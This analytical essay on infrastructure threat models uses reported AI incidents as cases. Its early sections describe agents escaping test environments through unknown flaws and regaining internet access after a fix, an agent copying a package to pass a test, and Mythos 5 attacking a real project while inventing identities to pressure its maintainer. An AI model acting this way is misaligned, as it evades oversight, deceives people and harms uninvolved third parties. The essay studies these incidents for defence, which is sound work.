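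The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and continued. Mythos 5 first reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic later found another break-in, from January 2026.

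Observers have had trouble naming these events. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) combines the two usual categories in his title, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. SecurityWeek calls Mythos 5's behaviour "reckless", which normally describes someone who knows of a danger and goes ahead. According to an opinion article in Eurasia Review, *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA have since given such events their own category, the "control incident", in voluntary practices published on 16 October. They define it as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, when neither an operator nor an adversary directed it.

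### Two properties that "malicious" joins

The table gives the answers to the four questions for all five cases.

| Case | Who meant harm | Who acted deliberately | What searched for a way past defences | Whose error helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline | The criminals, though probably not to drivers | The criminals, and the company when it stopped the flow | The criminals | The company's, for leaving an old account open |
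| NotPetya | Its makers, at least towards Ukraine | Its makers | Its makers, but only before the release | Victims' that had not divided their networks |
| Stuxnet | Its makers | Its makers | Its makers | Not publicly established |
| OpenAI's agents | Nobody | OpenAI, in testing with fewer safeguards; arguably the agents | The agents | OpenAI's, for missing early warnings |
| Anthropic's models | Nobody | Anthropic and its partner, in running the tests; arguably the models | The models | Anthropic's and its partner's, for the open connection |

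An intent to do harm and a search for ways past defences can occur separately. Human attackers usually have the intent and also do the searching, so "malicious" can refer to either without causing confusion. NotPetya's makers intended harm, but the malware did not search for new methods once released. OpenAI's agents searched persistently, although nobody wished Hugging Face any harm.

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK* that fields from aviation to nuclear energy traditionally distinguish safety from security by whether harm is intended. Prosecutors and diplomats need to know about intention, but for an engineer designing a barrier, it is more important to know whether anything will look for gaps in it.

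OpenAI's timeline shows that the agents kept searching after a repair. On 4 July, heavy agent activity put an internal server out of service. Security staff blocked one of the routes the agents had been using and then rebuilt the server. The timeline records the rebuilt server on 8 July, and agents regained internet access through it that day. NIST calls this threat shifting when a human adversary does it.

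Numbers matter too. Suppose each run of an agent has a 1-in-5,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier, and a company starts 20,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^20,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−4) ≈ 98%

If 20,000 copies of a controller have the same wrong setting, they all make the same attempt, so a barrier that stops one under given conditions stops them all. If the agents can communicate, as OpenAI's did, every agent can copy another's success. β, the fraction of failures that are shared, then rises towards 1 even though the agents have different tasks.

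Anthropic's six break-ins amount to about one in 23,500 runs. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 agents a day would have a break-in every three or four weeks. But the rate cannot be applied directly to a power company, because Anthropic had instructed its models to attack something and had removed the usual safeguards.

People have always got around safeguards without malice, as when an employee props open a fire door or carries a file past a firewall on a USB stick to finish a job. AI agents can do this on a much larger scale, and not only in security tests. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, used a digital key it had found elsewhere. None of the break-ins at Hugging Face or at Anthropic's victims is known to have shut down critical infrastructure, but CISA (2026) says that organisations are increasingly putting AI agents into "mission-critical environments", where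 a workaround could have physical effects.

### The view that these were accidents of configuration

Anthropic at first described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment means that the model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic had told its models to attack and had wrongly said that nothing they could reach was real, so on this view the error lay in what the models were told. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* likewise says that the incidents were not caused by a model deciding to break out. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an incident database, treats the case as a malfunction due to misconfiguration, though an AI system generated that description and it is not an official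 OECD view.

OpenAI's incident was, similarly, arguably a failure of oversight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one team noticed agents using a message board and the internet, but the leaders who handled the server failure in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that critics of the industry blame many of the year's incidents on the companies' security lapses.

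The critics are right that people are responsible, since people chose to run these tests and could have contained them. Closing the connection would have prevented all three of Anthropic's July cases. But misconfiguration is a poor explanation of what happened at OpenAI. Its agents had no open connection and got out through previously unknown flaws in a system that OpenAI had tested.

A model may search for flaws in the systems around it without being told to attack anything, if that is an easier way to score well. OpenAI describes an agent whose task was to recreate a software package. The agent instead exploited an unknown flaw in the test's interface, copied the original package and submitted it as its own work.

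Better evidence comes from tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Eurasia Review reports unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in later trials the model often continued even after AISI had told it that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test. When Anthropic repeatedly replayed the run from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions.

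The four models behaved differently, so configuration does not explain everything. The 83% is probably not a typical rate, because the replays began partway through a run in which Mythos 5 had gone on to attack, but the gap between the models is too wide to ignore. Anthropic has also changed its position. About a month after its first account, it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment issues, one of which it calls "motivated reasoning". OpenAI similarly considered its own case a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

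An investigator could reasonably record these incidents as non-malicious, with human error among the causes, as long as they also note that an agent searched for a way past the defences. Otherwise, a reader might conclude that correcting a setting had solved the problem.

### Causes further back

Arguments about whether to blame the engineers or the model concern the last steps before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to a careless engineer or a malicious user, when the causes often lie further back, in the incentives and competition around them. They call such causes structural, a different use of the word from NIST's. Their test is whether the risk would have stayed about the same if one person had behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful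 to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

Their main example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

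Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention a disputed theory that railway timetables contributed to the outbreak of the First World War because they forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. In that case the railways worked as their designers intended, and nobody misused them.

The AI incidents partly fit their argument. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures within months of each other, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that by late September AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many were probably minor, but one careless employee is unlikely to explain so many. OpenAI said that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", and slower research is harder to accept when competitors aren't slowing down. Power companies could face similar pressure if all of them were trying to save money.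 If they all shortened the trial runs of new AI controllers, replacing the engineer at one company would hardly change the overall risk of a blackout.

One reply is that structural causes are not a third kind of incident, because every accident and every attack has incentives behind it. An investigator asked to classify the Uber crash as either "accident" or "structural" would have no good way to choose. The 2004 taxonomy of faults already has a category for what the engineers did, deliberate but non-malicious faults, and the pressure on them explains why they did it. Careful accident investigators also look well beyond the immediate trigger. ENTSO-E's panel traced the Iberian blackout to Spain's rules for renewable plants as well as to the first generator that disconnected.

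Zwetsloot and Dafoe could accept most of this, since they want a structural view to complement the other two. Their railway example shows a gap in the usual division, because it involves harm without any malfunction or misuse. The gap is smaller for infrastructure breakdown, where by definition something has stopped working and investigators can look for a trigger. Their argument is more useful for judging whether a failure will recur. If Uber had dismissed the engineers but kept up the pressure on their unit, their successors would have had the same reason to switch off the brake.

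## How much weight a threat model should give to causes without an adversary

An infrastructure company can't protect itself fully against every cause of failure, so its threat model has to help it decide where to spend. The company could weight causes by how often they have occurred, by the loss it expects from each, or by how much loss an extra dollar of spending would prevent. These rules can give the same company very different priorities.

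### Frequency, expected loss and loss prevented

The table describes an invented electricity company with three causes of failure.

| Cause | Incidents per year | Loss per incident | Expected loss per year | Weight by frequency | Weight by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | 10 | $0.1 million | $1.0 million | 76% | 29% |
| Attack | 0.1 | $12 million | $1.2 million | 1% | 35% |
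| Storms | 3 | $0.4 million | $1.2 million | 23% | 35% |

A company that weighted causes by frequency would almost ignore attacks, although attacks cost it more per year than misconfiguration. If it had only five years of records, there would be a 61% chance that the records contained no successful attack. European trust service providers would make the same mistake if they relied on frequency, since a few malicious incidents cause most of their losses.

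Frequency can mislead about natural hazards too. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) points out that records of a river's flow may cover only 50 to 100 years. That is too short to give a reliable figure for a flood that comes once in 1,000 years. Hydrologists can extend the record by looking for traces of ancient floods in the landscape, but a company that gave an AI system control of its breakers last month has no similar way to extend its record.

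Expected loss is a better guide, but it doesn't measure how much a given amount of spending would reduce the loss. Burying every power line might prevent nearly all of this company's storm losses, but if it cost $3 million a year to save $1.2 million, the company would do better to accept the damage.

To find out how much loss its spending would prevent, the company has to compare controls rather than causes. Suppose it is considering three:

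- staged release with rollback, which cuts misconfiguration losses by 60% and attack losses by 10%;
- network segmentation, which means dividing the network so that each device can reach only the devices it needs. This cuts misconfiguration losses by 15% and attack losses by 50%;
- manual fallback, which means keeping the staff and equipment to run the grid by hand. This cuts all three losses by 30%.

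The next table gives the results in millions of dollars a year.

| Control | Cost | Misconfiguration loss prevented | Attack loss prevented | Storm loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release with rollback | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Network segmentation | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Manual fallback | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Staged release and manual fallback have the same net gain, but staged release prevents $2.40 of loss for each dollar spent, compared with $1.70 for manual fallback. A company short of money should therefore start with staged release.

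If the company's threat model listed only attackers, the company would count only the attack column. Segmentation would show a net gain of $0.10 million, while staged release would appear to lose $0.18 million and manual fallback $0.24 million. The company would buy the least valuable of the three controls and reject the other two. Leaving out attacks would also be a mistake, because segmentation would then appear to lose $0.35 million a year and manual fallback would barely pay for itself.

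### What the calculation needs

The calculation needs an estimate of how well each control works against each cause, which is much harder to find than a count of past incidents. Outage records show what failed, but rarely what a different control would have prevented. A company can get some of this information by testing. For example, it can enter wrong settings in a copy of its control system and count how many a trial release catches, or switch off automated control during a quiet night and time how long the staff take to restore supply by hand.

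A threat model also has to consider controls together, because two of them can prevent the same loss. If each control removes its percentage of the loss the others leave, staged release and manual fallback together have a net gain of $0.62 million, not the $0.84 million obtained by adding their separate gains. Segmentation is worth buying by itself, but adding it to the other two would cost $0.50 million and prevent only another $0.42 million in losses.

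The expected losses are uncertain too. If the attack rate tripled, attacks would cost $3.6 million a year. Segmentation would come first with a net gain of $1.45 million, ahead of manual fallback at $1.14 million and staged release at $0.66 million, and the company should buy all three. But the company doesn't need to know the attack rate exactly. If it can afford only one control, the best choice changes at two points:

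| Expected attack loss per year | Best single control |
|---|---|
| Below $1.2 million | Staged release with rollback |
| $1.2 million to $2.05 million | Manual fallback |
| Above $2.05 million | Network segmentation |

An analyst who is sure the figure is above $3 million has no reason to spend another month deciding whether it is $4 million or $5 million.

Uncertainty about storm losses can matter as much. The National Research Council says that even mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10. If this company's storm losses were a third of its estimate, the net gain from manual fallback would fall to $0.18 million. If they were three times the estimate, it would rise to $1.14 million.

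Another objection is that the three losses should not be added together at all. The National Research Council concluded that no single meaningful number could combine the risks of terrorism and natural disasters, partly because their social, psychological and political effects differ so much, and it advised DHS not to try. It was more optimistic about using one model to compare ways of reducing risk, since the same investment may help against several causes. That supports comparing controls, provided the company still shows the losses from each cause separately, because a board might reasonably prefer preventing one $12 million attack to preventing 120 small misconfigurations with the same total loss.

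### The dispute over giving attacks a probability

The $1.2 million for attacks is the most questionable figure in the example. A common way to produce it is the formula that DHS has used for terrorism:

risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S | A) is the probability that an attack succeeds, and C is the loss from a successful attack. Analysts also call these threat, vulnerability and consequence. If the electricity company faces a serious attempt in 40% of years, a quarter of attempts succeed and each success costs $12 million, the result is 0.4 × 0.25 × 12 = $1.2 million a year.

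*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) objects that the formula leaves out correlations between its terms. Suppose that, in the example, attempts succeed 45% of the time when the company's security staff are on holiday and 5% of the time otherwise, and that the two periods are equally long. The average is still 25%. But an attacker who waits for the holidays succeeds 45% of the time, so the expected loss is $2.16 million, which is enough by itself to move segmentation to first place.

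Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the use of probabilities. They accept that absolute probabilities of attack are very hard to estimate, but say experts find it easier to judge which of two attacks is more likely. They also prefer numbers to the words intelligence agencies would otherwise use. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of its authors, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had understood much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

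Ezell and his co-authors answer the objection that attackers adapt by arguing that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time. An analyst can estimate the risk under current defences and reassess it when the defences change. They consider this not fundamentally different from estimating the probability of an engineering failure or a natural disaster.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reject this comparison. Attackers, unlike storms, can respond to a forecast. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who learns how the defender has ranked five possible attacks. If he avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they are too difficult, he will choose the middle one, and the ranking will be wrong because he saw it. Another attacker, who knows little about his chances,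 might trust the defender's analysis and try whatever it ranks as most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then turn out to be right, even one from a random number generator.

Most infrastructure companies keep their threat models secret, which weakens this argument. But Brown and Cox also have an example in which the attacker never sees the analysis. It involves past attacks by two methods:

| Attackers | Successes with method A | Successes with method B |
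|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Total | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Method B works about twice as well as method A for both groups, and it looks safer in the totals only because the elite attackers have rarely used it. A defender who sees only the totals will think method A is four times as dangerous and strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences push the elite attackers towards method B, more of their attacks will succeed.

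Ezell responded that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. They also cited psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasts, which they summarised as finding experts slightly less useful than random guesses. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments identified people who predicted political events much better than chance.

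Brown and Cox disprove the general claim, since one counterexample is enough and they give several. But their examples are invented, so they show that the formula can mislead without showing how often it does. Their own method also relies on probabilities, because the defender still has to estimate how likely each attack is to succeed.

Criminals who scan the internet for default passwords and attack whatever they find behave somewhat like a hazard, because exposed companies suffer most. An insurer with thousands of customers can estimate a rate for such attacks, though it will change when criminals find a new method. But if a state has chosen one power company and is studying its network, an average over other companies won't show when it intends to act. The attackers who hit Polish energy sites in December 2025 behaved in both ways. They hit many wind farms through the same weakness, but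 they explored the smaller heat plant's network for a week and may have been inside the larger plant's for months.

The usual methods of probability work for ordinary misconfigurations because these mistakes don't adapt to defenses, and a company that enters 10,000 settings a year can count how many are wrong. But when an AI agent keeps looking for new ways around its limits, as OpenAI's did, past success rates predict its behavior as poorly as they predict a human attacker's.

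### Planning for an opponent who responds

A defender can model the attacker's decision instead of assigning attacks a fixed probability. Cox recommends two-level optimisation, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least harm. For example, a company that protects its main control centre has to consider whether the attacker would target the backup centre instead.

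Brown and Cox show how much depends on what the attacker can find out. In their example, an attacker can strike one of two ports, with a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack on an undefended port kills 1 million people. The defender can either reduce this to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at both. The attacker wants only to succeed and does not care how many people die.

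With no further information, the attacker will attack port B, so the defender should protect port B. But the attacker may be able to learn in advance whether an attack on port B would work. If it wouldn't, which happens 40% of the time, he will try port A instead. The table shows the expected deaths in these two cases and in a third, where he can learn about both ports and attacks port A if both attacks would succeed.

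| What the attacker learns first | Defend A only | Defend B only | Defend both partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. Here that option is to defend both ports partly, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000. If the attacker turns out to know nothing, this choice results in 60,000 more expected deaths than necessary.

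Robust optimisation has a weakness of its own, which the electricity company's budget illustrates. Suppose its analysts can say only that attacks cost between $0.4 million and $3.6 million a year. The net gains, in millions of dollars, are then:

| Control | Attack loss of 0.4 | Attack loss of 1.2 | Attack loss of 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release with rollback | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Network segmentation | –0.15 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
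| Manual fallback | 0.18 | 0.42 | 1.14 |

The worst case is always the highest attack rate, so robust optimisation selects segmentation, even though segmentation would lose money if attacks were rare. The choice depends entirely on the top of the range, which an analyst who fears attacks can set as high as she likes.

An alternative is to minimise regret, the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. Staged release could fall short by as much as $0.79 million and segmentation by $0.49 million, but manual fallback by no more than $0.31 million. Manual fallback does reasonably well in every column, so it is a good choice for a company that doesn't trust its estimate of the attack rate.

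Other models deal with attackers and natural hazards together. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models an attacker who chooses how much effort to make, not just whether to attack. A stronger defence may lead him to give up or to try harder to make up for it. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) lets the defender divide spending between protection against disasters, terrorism and both, and varies who moves first. The order matters in practice because a company that announces its defences may deter an attacker, but it also tells him what to avoid.

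These models are only as good as their assumptions about what the attacker wants. A criminal who wants a ransom, a state preparing for a war and an employee with a grudge would respond differently to a new firewall. Each method has its limits, so Ezell and colleagues argue for using several side by side.

Scenarios need fewer assumptions about motives. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) starts with an asset's basic characteristics, uses them to generate a full set of plausible threats, and estimates how likely each threat is only near the end, before comparing costs and benefits. Companies can also hire a red team of experts to try to defeat their defences. However, the National Research Council warns that long lists of speculative attacks can disrupt planning.

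The scenario method also suits accidents without precedent, such as a national outage caused by AI. Following Leveson's advice, a grid company could start from a state it wants to avoid, such as a controller disconnecting healthy districts, and test whether operators can regain control in time. The test is useful even if nobody can say how likely each cause is.

### Controls that help against one cause and hurt against another

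Manual fallback does well in the budget example because it limits the harm after a failure, whatever the cause. Its value also depends less on guesses about attackers. If intruders got around segmentation by stealing a supplier's password, so that it prevented only 20% of attack losses instead of 50%, segmentation would lose the company $0.11 million a year. A crew that can run a substation by hand would still be useful. Brown and Cox draw a similar conclusion for national policy. They want DHS to calculate where investment would most improve the resilience of infrastructure, instead of guessing where the risk is highest.

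Some controls reduce one risk but increase another. For example, Gartner recommends an override mode for AI, which an intruder could seize. Suppose the override cuts the electricity company's yearly misconfiguration losses by 40%, or $0.40 million, but increases its attack losses by 20%, or $0.24 million. The override is worth having if it costs less than $0.16 million a year. If the attack rate tripled, the override would increase the company's total losses.

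The company could reduce this danger by replacing the remote command with a key switch in the control room. If that limited the increase in attack losses to 5%, the override would be worth $0.34 million at the original attack rate and $0.22 million at the higher one, before costs. But an engineer at home could not use the switch, and nobody could use it if the control room were on fire.

Similar conflicts arise elsewhere:

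| Control | Helps against | Can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Locking an account after several wrong passwords | Intruders guessing passwords | An emergency in which a stressed operator mistypes hers |
| Shutting down a plant when a sensor reads too high | Equipment failure | An attack in which the intruder forges the reading |
| Buying controllers from three makers | One defect that disables every copy | Intrusion, because staff have three sets of accounts and patches to manage |
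| Installing patches immediately | Attacks on known flaws | Outages from faulty patches |

None of these is a reason to give up the control. For instance, a plant can require two of three sensors to agree before it shuts down, which makes a single forged reading harmless. But a safety team and a security team that work separately may each approve a change without noticing that it harms the other's work.

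Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that AI developers need the approaches of both safety engineers, who usually try to reduce the average loss over the conditions they expect, and security engineers, who try to reduce the largest loss an opponent could cause. They add that people who use one word for both tend to neglect one of them. As evidence, they searched a technical report on a large language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five in a passage about securing AI. Counting words is a crude test, but the result fits their other example. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk management rules for medical devices, yet in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity.

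Threat models can also neglect accidents. Qi and colleagues warn that people who think only about determined attackers may dismiss inexpensive measures because an attacker could get around them. For example, an intruder with enough access can switch off a range check that rejects a frequency threshold of 0.1 hertz, but the check would still catch an engineer's misplaced decimal.

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, makes the model harder to manipulate but can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. A grid company that trained its demand-forecasting model this way might be better protected against forged meter readings but make slightly worse forecasts every day. Whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often anyone forges readings, so the company still needs at least a rough estimate of the attack rate.

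### All-hazards and risk-informed rules

European law settles part of the question by requiring accidents and natural events to be considered as well as attacks. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires the organisations it covers to take this all-hazards approach to cybersecurity, which includes protecting the physical surroundings of their systems from events such as floods. A companion directive on critical entities, from the same year, covers risks other than cybersecurity and requires governments to assess accidents, natural disasters, public health emergencies and hostile acts such as terrorism.

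The critical entities directive gave governments until 17 January 2026 to make their first assessments and until 17 July 2026 to identify the companies it covers. Each company has nine months from notification to assess its own risks. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2, mainly to clarify the rules and make compliance easier.

In the United States, an executive order of March 2025 called for a shift in infrastructure policy "from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach". The order told officials to review existing policies within 180 days and recommend revisions to the president, but did not make the change itself.

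A company can take an approach that is both "all-hazards" and "risk-informed", because the first phrase describes which causes to consider and the second describes how to decide among them. NIS2 requires measures proportionate to the likelihood and severity of incidents, so a company far from any river can spend less on floods than on hackers. The National Research Council made a similar distinction when it rejected a single all-hazards number but supported looking for investments that help against several hazards.

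The difference matters most for causes with no confirmed incidents. An official who takes "risk-informed" to mean "based on past incidents" would give almost no weight to a national outage caused by misconfigured AI, because nobody has confirmed one. Under an all-hazards rule, a company that lets AI operate its breakers would have to consider what a wrong setting could do, though it might still compare the costs and decide to spend its money on protection against storms.
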